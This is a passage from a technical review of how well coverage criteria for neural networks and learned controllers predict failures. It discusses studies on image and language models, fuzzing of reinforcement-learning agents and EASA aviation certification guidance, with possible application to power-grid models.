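In a new and more informative control, the researchers retrained networks on two kinds of altered image, all of which the network had misread. One kind raised coverage and the other left it unchanged. If coverage identified the more useful mistakes, the first kind should have produced better networks. The researchers found no significant difference on any of 11 measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of image were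 equally useful.) The paper doesn't report the size of the differences, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The gradient-based attacks again produced a significantly higher share of mistakes than DeepHunter, but the two approaches found different mistakes. Retraining on gradient attacks lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images, and did not improve it even when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to the kinds of pixel changes that gradient attacks can make. A tester who used only gradient attacks would therefore have missed failures that DeepHunter's coverage-guided search found.

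This is evidence for DeepHunter, but not necessarily for coverage, because the comparison didn't include a version of DeepHunter that altered images at random and ignored coverage. Such a version might have found the same failures.

### Counting distinct faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to count the causes of a network's mistakes instead of the mistakes themselves, using six combinations of networks and image datasets. A network may misread many images for the same reason, so a test set can have a high error rate but reveal only one problem.

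1. They collected every image that the network misread, from both the training and test data.
2. They described each image by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate image-recognition network, and added its true class and the class the network had chosen.
3. They compressed these descriptions to fewer dimensions.
4. A clustering program grouped images that lay close together and discarded isolated ones.
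5. They treated each group as one fault.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check the groups, the researchers retrained two networks on 85% of the images in one group and tested them on the remaining 15%. Averaged over the ten largest groups, the retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of these held-out images correctly, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Images in the same group therefore seem to share something that retraining can fix. The class labels may explain part of this, because the grouping uses them. A network retrained on cats that it had mistaken for dogs may just become more likely to answer "cat".

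The researchers then drew 60 random test sets of ordinary images at each of five fixed sizes, from 100 to 1,000. For each set, they counted the faults it revealed and calculated seven neural coverage scores and two measures of diversity. The measure they favour is geometric diversity:

diversity = det(V Vᵀ),

where each row of V holds the VGG-16 features of one image. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. For (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are nearly the same, it is only 0.01. If one image duplicates another, it is zero.

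There were 30 comparisons for each score. The table shows how many gave a significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

| Score | Significant positive correlations out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
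| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The neural criteria succeeded in 18 of 210 comparisons. If they were unrelated to faults, chance would produce about five successes, so there may be a weak relationship.

The contrast with geometric diversity is less sharp than it looks in the table. With 60 test sets, a correlation must be slightly above 0.25 to be significant. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, geometric diversity's correlation of 0.26 at one size was significant, while neuron coverage's 0.25 at another size was not. On the two MNIST networks, geometric diversity's correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.39. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in rank, so even the best score leaves most differences between test sets unexplained.

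Geometric diversity may also have had an advantage because it uses VGG-16 features, as does the grouping of faults. A test set that varies more in those features might reach more fault groups for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by grouping all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. On two networks, test sets that reached more of these general groups did not reveal more faults. This makes it less likely that the shared features alone explain the result, but the comparison is still uneven because the neural criteria use activations from the network under test.

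In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the plain error rate. The researchers conclude that repeated mistakes hid the connection. That explanation is less convincing for small test sets. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 17% of the test images, and its mistakes were grouped into 187 faults. A set of 100 images would contain about 17 mistakes, which would fall into about 16 faults if the groups were equal in size. The two counts would then be almost the same, although unequal groups would widen the gap. The paper gives no figures for the preliminary experiments that might explain the difference.

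### Errors and noise in language models

The newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers transformers, the kind of network used in modern chatbots. Its main results come from three models: BERT, which reads and classifies text; Llama 2, which writes text one piece at a time; and T5, which combines the two designs. The largest has 7 billion parameters.

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made small changes to letters or words to produce 5,000 altered copies that the model still classified correctly, which they call noise, and 5,000 that it got wrong. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. The researchers then added each set of copies to the original texts and measured the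 rise in coverage.

This design separates the effect of a mistake from the effect of adding more texts. The table gives the rise in percentage points, first for noise and then for errors. The last criterion estimates how many of the links between neurons a test set reveals.

| Criterion | Text-writing models | Text-reading models | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
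| 100-section coverage | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Boundary coverage rose by about 20 points whether or not the model made mistakes. Across all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type, errors raised coverage by an average of only 0.32 percentage points more than noise did. The paper gives 0.32 in its stated finding, but 0.28 in a nearby passage, and the rounded values in its table average 0.23. The conclusion is the same for all three figures.

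The researchers repeated the comparison on five subsamples. In 16 of the 26 cases they could test, errors raised coverage significantly more than noise did. The criteria can therefore respond to errors, but usually too weakly to help a tester who sees only the total score. Neuron coverage in text-generation models is an exception, because errors raised it about twice as much as noise did.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which may have reduced the differences. A misspelled word may change some activations sharply, but averaging them with those of 20 unchanged words would shrink that change.

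The criteria did better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two repetitive sets, which they made by altering a small subset of the originals many times. One repetitive set was the same size as the original set and the other was larger. A good diversity score should rank the original set first, the larger repetitive set second and the smaller one last. On classification tasks, the criteria produced this order in 26 of 33 cases, although the values printed in the paper do not give this order for one of the 26. With translation and summarisation included, they produced it in 44 of 55 cases.

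The larger repetitive set contained more texts than the original, so test-set size can't explain these results. Most failures came from NLC, the covariance score reviewed earlier, or from neuron coverage with a low threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts and both repetitive sets each activated every neuron in BERT.

The coverage criteria also detected missing classes. In 30 of 33 cases, coverage was highest for 5,000 texts from two classes, lower for 5,000 texts from one class, and lowest for 2,500 texts from one class. This is mainly useful when the texts are unlabeled, since a developer could otherwise count the labels.

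### Combining criteria to guide a search

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage can guide a search for mistakes. A program altered 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words until it had produced 10,000 new texts. In the guided versions of the search, the program kept any text that raised coverage and altered it further.

| Guidance | Mistakes in 10,000 texts | Extra time |
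|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The combined search raised the share of mistakes by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%, finding 29% more mistakes than random changes did. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match these figures.) Neuron coverage alone added only 15 mistakes, which is well within chance, since the total would typically vary by about 37 between runs.

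The result supports using several criteria together, though two features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit. First, the guided program altered some texts repeatedly, whereas the researchers describe the random baseline as changing the original texts. Repeated changes can alter a text's meaning, and the model's new answer may then be correct. Second, the researchers fixed the number of texts instead of the running time. A random search could have used the extra 265 seconds to try more texts and might have found as many mistakes.

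For translation and summarisation, the guided search reduced a standard measure of output quality by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes, but took over two hours longer.

### Covering the inputs instead of the neurons

If neural criteria mainly detect variety, a tester can use geometric diversity to measure the variety of the inputs directly, without inspecting or running the network. But the test set must contain fewer images than there are features, and the tester has to remove duplicates first. Like NLC, geometric diversity has no maximum.

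Other input-based scores do have a maximum. Byun and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, and Dola and colleagues (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, train a separate network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, then measure the combinatorial coverage of these numbers. Byun and colleagues call their version manifold coverage. Dola and colleagues also leave out images that look unlike the training data, so a tester can't raise the score with meaningless noise.

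Byun and colleagues found their score about as effective as the neural criteria and a useful complement to them. Dola and colleagues report that theirs detects varied features better than neural criteria do. Both results support measuring inputs, but a score that detects more variety does not necessarily find more distinct faults. These scores also miss any failure-causing feature that the compression leaves out. Testing that leaves out unfamiliar images can miss real failures too, because some occur on inputs unlike the training data.

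### The effect of test-set size

Some early studies added thousands of adversarial images to a test set, which tends to raise both coverage and the number of mistakes the model makes. Most of the correlation between the two disappears when researchers control for the size of the test set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found few significant correlations between coverage and mistakes among sets of equal size, and Ren and colleagues found that adding harmless texts raised coverage almost as much as adding texts that caused errors.

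Chen and colleagues object to fixing the size of the test suite because programmers add tests in order to exercise more behaviour. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because a tester can add a thousand images without knowing what they will exercise. Coverage and the number of mistakes will both rise, but the tester will learn little more from coverage than from the number of images. The objection is stronger when a tester uses coverage to choose each new input, as in Ren and colleagues' guided search. Some of the better results for coverage also come from testing of this kind.

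### From images and text to power grids

None of these studies tested a power-grid model. The models most like controllers were the two steering networks tested by Harel-Canada and colleagues. For these networks, the 12 available correlations between neuron coverage and defects ranged from −0.45 to 0.30, so none was strongly positive. However, the researchers tested single images, so the steering angle didn't affect the next camera image. Yang and colleagues cite a preliminary study by Trujillo and colleagues (2020), which found neuron coverage ineffective for testing networks trained by reinforcement learning.

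Many grid models are small networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Two of Harel-Canada and colleagues' digit readers have this structure and were trained on the same images, yet the correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.07 for one and from −0.67 to 0.76 for the other. Dong and colleagues also found that some correlations changed sign between types of network. A developer therefore can't assume that a criterion that worked on one grid model will work on another.

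Saturation may be a bigger problem for small networks. At a threshold of zero, 100 ordinary images activated 96% of the 478 neurons in the smaller digit reader. A grid classifier with 60 neurons could reach full coverage after a few dozen operating points.

Input diversity is easier to measure for power grids than for images. Loads, voltages and generator outputs are already meaningful numbers, so a developer doesn't need a separate network to extract features. Like fill distance, geometric diversity would still depend on the choice of units, and it would be higher for extreme states because longer feature vectors span a larger volume.

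Grid developers could also test the link between coverage and faults more directly, because a simulator can label every operating point and show which contingency and limit a classifier got wrong. Developers could then count distinct faults by physical cause instead of by clusters of image features. They could draw many test sets of equal size and check whether those with higher neural coverage reveal more of these faults. Until someone does this, the case for using neural coverage on grid models rests on weak and inconsistent results from other kinds of neural network.

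## Tests of controllers in closed loop: state coverage against failures found

A controller's actions change the state it encounters next, whereas an image classifier's output has no effect on the next image. Suppose a learned dispatch program discharges a grid's batteries during a hot afternoon, leaving them empty by the evening peak, when the loss of one generator causes a blackout. Testing thousands of evening peaks as separate operating points could miss this failure if the battery levels came from records of human operators who always kept a reserve. Judging each action separately could also miss it, because no single afternoon action broke a limit.

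In a closed-loop test, the developer chooses the starting state, and sometimes later disturbances, and lets the controller act until it fails or time runs out. Most of the learned controllers in this research are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a high total reward. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the simulator generates such an agent's training data during training, so nobody knows in advance how far the data will extend.

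### Counting states and actions

The simplest score, state coverage, is the share of state cells that the controller enters in at least one test.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes several refinements that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. These refinements all define the space to cover as the ranges of states and actions seen during training.

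- State-boundary coverage measures whether the tests reach the edges of the state ranges.
- k-multisection state coverage divides the state space into equal sections and gives the share that the tests reach.
- State-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the tests, divided by the number of possible pairs.
- Optimized state coverage counts values of single state variables, pairs of variables or larger groups, much as combinatorial coverage does.

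State-action coverage is hard to interpret for a controller that always takes the same action within a state cell. With 1,000 cells and four possible actions, there are 4,000 pairs, but such a controller can reach at most 1,000 of them, so its score cannot exceed 25%. A problem with all four scores is that they rely on training ranges, so tests can reach 100% without entering any state outside those ranges.

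Kusari's own score compresses the states met in training into a two-dimensional map and counts the occupied squares. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, choosing starting states to fill gaps in the map raised this score by 19.5% after 1,000 episodes, and the reward per episode by 42.3%. But the program increasingly restarted from slight variations of its highest-scoring start, doing so about 86% of the time by the last episode. Easier starts may therefore explain much of the extra reward, and Kusari did not count failures.

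### A full grid that missed four kinds of failure

Jiang and colleagues compared coverage with failures directly, using a simulated five-motor robot for eye surgery. In each test, the robot must pull a needle straight out through a small entry port without touching the surrounding tissue. Two angles and the needle's depth describe the starting position, and the researchers divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells.

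The failures fall into seven patterns, based on the needle tip's path up to the first violation. In the most common pattern, the tip moves from inside the eye straight into forbidden tissue. In a rarer one, it leaves safely through the port and then hits tissue from outside. A test that ended when the needle came out would have counted such a run as a pass.

The researchers chose starts in three ways. A systematic search tested one start per cell, a random search drew starts freely, and a genetic search repeatedly altered and recombined starts that looked dangerous. Using the same cells throughout, they ran each search in three coordinate systems: the angles and depth, the tip's position in space, and a statistical compression of the motor settings.

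| Coordinates | Search | Runs | Cells reached | Failures | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles and depth | Systematic | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Angles and depth | Random | 18,412 | 52.22% | 624 | 6 |
| Angles and depth | Genetic | 18,412 | 11.72% | 16,477 | 7 |
| Tip position | Systematic | 3,846 | 47.78% | 384 | 3 |
| Tip position | Random | 18,412 | 51.03% | 943 | 1 |
| Tip position | Genetic | 18,412 | 21.33% | 12,526 | 2 |
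| Compressed motor settings | Systematic | 30,027 | 55.61% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Compressed motor settings | Random | 18,412 | 49.96% | 409 | 1 |
| Compressed motor settings | Genetic | 18,412 | 9.34% | 14,408 | 2 |

Testing every cell revealed only three of the seven patterns, but the genetic search found all seven while reaching less than 12% of the cells.

The contrast is weaker than it appears from these figures. The random and genetic searches each consisted of four batches of 4,603 runs, and the table averages coverage across the batches but totals the failures and patterns. Together, the four random batches could have reached up to 95% of the cells, and the four genetic batches up to 47%.

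The random search also had 3.6 times as many runs as the systematic one, and five of its six patterns appeared between one and five times each. A random selection of 5,075 of its runs would contain about four patterns on average, one more than the systematic search found. The number of runs could therefore account for most of the difference between the two searches.

The genetic and random searches had equal numbers of runs, but the seventh pattern appeared in only one run. The genetic search had a clearer advantage in producing rare failures, which it did much more often. For example, it found 392 runs in which the first recorded position was already in forbidden tissue, compared with five for the random search. However, the researchers started the genetic search with an estimate of the risky regions from earlier experiments. That prior knowledge and the feedback from failures during the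 search explain the result better than coverage does.

The two random searches in different coordinates are stronger evidence against relying on cell coverage. With the same number of runs and nearly the same coverage, one found six patterns and the other found only one, though the second found more failures in total. A likely reason is that all the needle's possible directions meet at the port, so starting positions spread evenly through space are rarely close to it.

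Jiang and colleagues also tested an older version of the controller with a known defect that appears only when two motors are near their limits. In random testing, repairing the defect had no visible effect on the overall failure rate, which was 3.33% before the repair and 3.39% after. The genetic search placed 13 to 14 times as many tests near those limits and was better at detecting the repair, with its failure rate falling from 91.26% to 89.49%.

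This controller is conventional software, not a neural network, so the experiment tests whether covering input cells exposes failures but does not evaluate neural coverage criteria.

### Rewarding unfamiliar behaviour

There is little evidence on neuron coverage for learned agents. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a preliminary study by Trujillo and colleagues that compared neuron coverage with reward for two networks that learned Mountain Car, a simple game in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. High coverage did not go with high reward. Agents that explored excessively could reach maximum coverage through actions that did not help them. The study examined coverage itself rather than a search method, but it measured reward instead of failures found.

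Other researchers use the novelty of a controller's behaviour to guide fuzzing, which runs many slightly altered test cases and keeps the promising ones to alter again. *MDPFuzz* (Pang et al., 2021) fits a Gaussian mixture to the sequences of states seen so far. It treats a sequence that is unlikely under this mixture as novel and favours the test case that produced it.

The program was tested on neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. After the first four hours, it found hardly any new crashes without the freshness guidance. With the guidance, it found 37 more in the next eight hours and covered a larger part of the state space.

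*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* reached the opposite conclusion. 

In this 2025 replication, the researchers repeated the comparison, varied the fuzzer's settings and added a random-testing baseline. In most cases, the fuzzer found more failures with the freshness guidance switched off. Without that guidance, the fuzzer still favours starting states with low rewards, so any gain from it comes from that preference and not from coverage.

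The cost of calculating freshness may be part of the reason. He and colleagues measured up to about one second per test for MDPFuzz, which uses up much of a 12-hour time limit. Their own program, CureFuzz, needs about a hundredth of a second or less. It uses two small neural networks, T and P. T has random weights that never change, and the program trains P to copy T's output on every state it meets. The novelty of a state s is the copying error:

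novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

The error is small for familiar kinds of state and large for new ones. CureFuzz favours starts that lead to novel states, to low rewards, or to very different endings after a slight alteration. He and colleagues compared it with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose varied scenarios. Each entry gives state coverage with five bins per variable, then the average number of crashes. (For the walking robot, coverage counts ground types instead of bins.)

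| Controller | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.3% / 120 | 5.0% / 158 | 8.0% / 295 |
| Car, trained to imitate an expert | 6.4% / 86 | 6.7% / 113 | 7.2% / 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5.3% / 183 | 6.7% / 138 | 11% / 268 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 0.034% / 52 | 0.021% / 185 | 0.059% / 85 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 0.065% / 126 | 0.011% / 281 | 0.42% / 658 |

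CureFuzz had the highest coverage on every controller and found the most crashes on four of the five. But between MDPFuzz and G-Model, the program with higher coverage found fewer crashes in four of the five cases. The coverage ranking also depends on cell size. On the first car, MDPFuzz had higher coverage than G-Model with five bins per variable, but G-Model had higher coverage with ten. In the shared space, G-Model had the lowest coverage but found the most crashes, because it concentrated on starts near the edges.

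When He and colleagues removed the novelty score from CureFuzz, it found 44% to 84% fewer crashes, and coverage fell too. This is good evidence that seeking unfamiliar behaviour helped CureFuzz. It doesn't show that a higher coverage score exposes more failures, because CureFuzz never uses the coverage cells to choose its tests. The experiment also had no random-testing baseline, and some of CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz may come from its speed.

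### Knowing where the hard cases are

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, included random testing in their comparison. Their method places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones, but begins with the tasks a person would expect to be hardest. For the pole on a cart, these tasks start far from the balanced position.

They used well-trained agents that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests, and counted the tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. The last row of the table gives a rough theoretical minimum for a tester who doesn't know where the failures are. If failures fill a share p of the starting conditions, each test has a chance p of hitting them, averaged over all the places they could be. Finding the first failure then takes about 1/(2p) tests on average, even if the tests are perfectly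 spaced.

| Method | Pole on a cart | Moon landing | Mountain Car | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-based testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Minimum without prior knowledge | 221 | 305 | 893 | 446 |

Failure-based testing produced the most evenly spread tests on all four tasks. On the pole and landing tasks, it beat the minimum by a factor of about four, more than even spacing alone could achieve, so targeting likely failures must account for much of the gain. On the humanoid robot, even spacing alone could explain the result, and the advantage over CureFuzz was not statistically significant.

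MDPFuzz and CureFuzz did much worse than random testing on the pole task. Every successful run there earns exactly the same reward, so low rewards give no warning that a failure is near. In Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after 96 tests on average. Its tests were less spread out than random ones, yet it needed less than a twentieth as many. (Lin and colleagues switched off its freshness guidance for the humanoid, where analysing a single test took about nine minutes.)

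The comparison favours methods that find one failure quickly, whereas fuzzers are often designed to find many. The counts also exclude the 2,000 passing runs that each fuzzer was given to start from. Still, the results show that a test method's success depends heavily on whether its assumptions fit the controller.

Broad coverage is still useful when those assumptions are wrong. Lin and colleagues examined agents trained with eight different algorithms and found that most failures clustered around the hard tasks. Others were isolated elsewhere, and their method found them only because it also spread tests across the whole space. Grid engineers could likewise start with heavy loads and weakened networks, then use the remaining runs to look for unexpected failures.

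### Failures that move when the controller improves

He et al. retrained the aircraft networks on the crashes that CureFuzz had found. A new CureFuzz search then found 55 crashes. They report this as a 73% reduction, but CureFuzz had supplied the training cases as well as the test cases.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, examined how the remaining failures change as policies improve. A simulated robot arm had to place a cube in a tray and let go. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a camera picture whether the arm had succeeded. In one kind of failure, which the researchers call a hover, the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor. If the cube is below the tray's rim, the rim can hide the gap from the camera. In a separate test, the model wrongly accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and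 none of 160 above it.

The arm followed a script with adjustable settings, such as the height at which it released the cube. After each round of 100 attempts, the researchers refitted the range of settings to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful. As a control, they also refitted it to all attempts. The judge did not influence training in either case. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

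| Measure | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training made the system safer overall, cutting undetected hovers from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But a larger share of the remaining hovers were below the rim, and the judge's miss rate rose to 50%. An evaluation based on the untrained arm's failures would have put it at 31%. Those failures included more hovers below the rim, but also many hovers that were easier to detect.

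A set of test cases the researchers designed earlier was more misleading. All its hovers for this tray and camera were above the rim, and the judge rejected every one. The set therefore covered hovers as a category but not the part of the state space where the judge failed.

Successful training accounts for only part of the shift, because refitting to all attempts produced more than half of the rise in the judge's miss rate without changing the success rate. The main result also comes from one judge, one task and one camera position. The arm was scripted, and its settings may have linked the height of failed attempts to that of successful ones, so a neural network controller might not show the same pattern.

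## Case reports: aviation certification trials and power-grid disturbances

The EU's aviation regulator asks developers of learned systems for evidence of coverage, and German researchers have calculated a coverage score for a collision-avoidance system. Investigators have reconstructed several large power-grid disturbances and, in some cases, checked whether the operators' studies and simulators had accounted for them.

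### What the EU regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out its expectations in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight. Two of its objectives concern coverage:

- DM-08 asks the developer to confirm that the operational design domain and the data sets are appropriate. EASA expects the test data to cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
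- LM-16 asks the developer to confirm that testing of the trained model is complete. EASA expects the performance tests to cover all pairs of parameters in the domain. It also expects coverage of the whole domain when the developer checks that small input changes, such as sensor noise, don't upset the model.

Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if they are independent samples with the right frequencies. To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each, much as cell coverage does. It sets no box size or minimum score, and says the assessment needs expert judgement in each case.

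Representativeness and coverage of rare states can conflict. A representative data set will probably miss a very rare encounter, and adding one deliberately makes the data overstate how common it is. One solution is to keep two test sets, one with realistic frequencies for estimating the failure rate and one that covers rare states. Under DM-08, however, the same test set should have both properties.

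EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data. One such limit is

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of independent training samples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and 1 − δ is the level of confidence. With two million samples, d = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the error rate on new data could be 17 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing the gap to 0.1 points would take about 170 billion samples. EASA accepts that these limits are often too loose for neural networks and suggests a large separate test set instead. It also warns that changing the model after a disappointing test may mean that the developer needs a new test set.

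None of this is binding yet. EASA describes the 2024 document as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. They expected the first industry standard for one, ED-324/ARP6983, later that year.

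EASA's first proposed rules on trustworthy AI date from 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. On 3 June 2026, the agency also published a proposed third issue of its guidance and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement, both of which matter for learned controllers.

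### What the research projects found

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget that EASA puts at €1.475 million. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

The researchers worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. They reviewed more than 80 publications and tools, then tested the most promising methods on small practice data sets, on larger ones, and finally on the three applications.

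The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports useful results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech. Most of the methods were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none was enough by itself. The researchers had identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, such as how the developer defines the domain, but no method could separate the effects of even a few. They call the resulting information "fuzzy" and say that experts must interpret it.

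In one method that EASA took from the project, the developer compresses the data to two or three dimensions, plots them, and looks for clusters and empty areas. The plot can reveal a large gap or hide it. For example, if points fill a cube except for a hollow in the middle, a flat picture of the cube shows no hole, because the points in front of the hollow and behind it cover it.

In the earlier ForMuLA project, EASA and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace applied mathematical proof methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last (EASA, *IPC Project ForMuLA*). Maintenance crews would use the estimate on the ground. The methods could check the network's stability and robustness, but the partners concluded that the methods needed further development to handle larger models.

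ForMuLA also checked its data for completeness. According to Stefani and colleagues, the researchers divided the data by mission type and operating environment, then judged the result by eye. They did not say how fine the divisions should be. Inspecting the data by eye is manageable with two categories, but nobody can inspect ten parameters at once this way.

### Checking the frequencies

For representativeness, the ForMuLA researchers compared the time an aircraft spends in each phase of flight with a bell curve specified in advance. Their main tool was the chi-squared test, which divides the range into k bins and calculates

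χ² = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ,

where n is the number of samples, pᵢ the intended share in bin i and qᵢ the observed share. The test rejects the data if χ² exceeds a threshold.

For a given mismatch in proportions, χ² grows in proportion to the number of samples, so a large enough data set will fail the test over a trivial difference. Suppose ten bins should each hold 10% of the data, but five hold 10.1% and five hold 9.9%. With 10,000 samples, χ² is 1, far below the usual threshold of 16.9. With 1.97 million samples, it is 197, and the data set fails. A small data set can pass despite a much larger mismatch.

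Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found the test unsuitable for data sets as large as theirs. They replaced it with two measures that do not grow with the number of samples. One is Cramér's V, a rescaled form of χ². The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The metric is zero when the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues call a value below 0.05 excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 good, and 0.5 or more a failure. These are their own guidelines, since EASA sets no limits.

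An empty bin would make D infinite, so they treat it as holding a share of one in a million. The share they choose can change the rating. If a parameter has 100 equally likely bins and one is empty, D is 0.08, which they would call good. With a share of one in a trillion, D would be 0.22, which is only moderate. They use the same value for every parameter, which makes the scores comparable but does not show that the value is right.

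Like the statistical distance that Xiao and colleagues used, D barely changes when rare conditions are missing from the data. An empty bin that should hold one in 10,000 samples adds only about 0.0004 to D.

Stefani and colleagues also check each parameter separately, so a grid data set could pass without containing any cold evenings when all the loads are high. A separate completeness check covers combinations. It comes second because adding samples to correct the frequencies changes which combinations the data contain. But adding samples to fill in missing combinations also changes the frequencies, so the developer then has to repeat the first check.

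The developer must also know the right frequencies. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking them from real data where they exist, or else from a reference simulation, a physical assumption such as a bell curve, or expert opinion, in that order of preference. If the target frequencies come from a simulator, a good score shows that the data resemble the simulator's output, but not that they resemble reality.

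### A collision-avoidance system with 55 million states

In their earlier paper, Stefani and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center calculated completeness for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. Five variables define its domain:

| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
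| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55,296,000 cells. To reduce this number, the researchers first put all values of the previous advice into one bin and did the same for the other aircraft's vertical speed. This divided the number of cells by 9 × 32, or 288. They then removed encounters they considered impossible or harmless.

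They then counted the cells reached by 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The first row of the next table gives an upper limit. The other aircraft flew level in every scenario, so each occupied cell in the second row corresponds to at most nine cells in the first, one for each previous advice.

| Definition of the domain | Cells | Cells reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | at most 58,095 | at most 0.11% |
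| Two variables collapsed | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Impossible and harmless encounters removed | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The first reduction removed 99.7% of the cells and raised the score at least thirtyfold without any new tests. It was a modelling choice rather than a physical limit, since other aircraft do climb and descend. The previous advice also matters, because VerticalCAS uses it to avoid switching back and forth between instructions. The same encounter can therefore produce different advice depending on the previous instruction, so a fault that appears only after one particular instruction could go unnoticed in a covered cell.

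Stefani and colleagues justify the reduction by saying they wanted to test the advice for different encounter geometries. That is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but the other aircraft's vertical speed, which they held constant because it was constant in their scenarios, is part of the geometry.

The second reduction is based on physics but depends on the same choice. One rule removes encounters in which the altitude gap is too large to close in time. With ten seconds left, an aircraft moving vertically at 3,200 feet per minute can cover 533 feet. The researchers add 100 feet, their threshold for a near collision, and exclude any gap above 633 feet. If the other aircraft can also move at that speed, the limit rises to 1,167 feet. The researchers acknowledge that the limit must include both speeds when both aircraft can manoeuvre.

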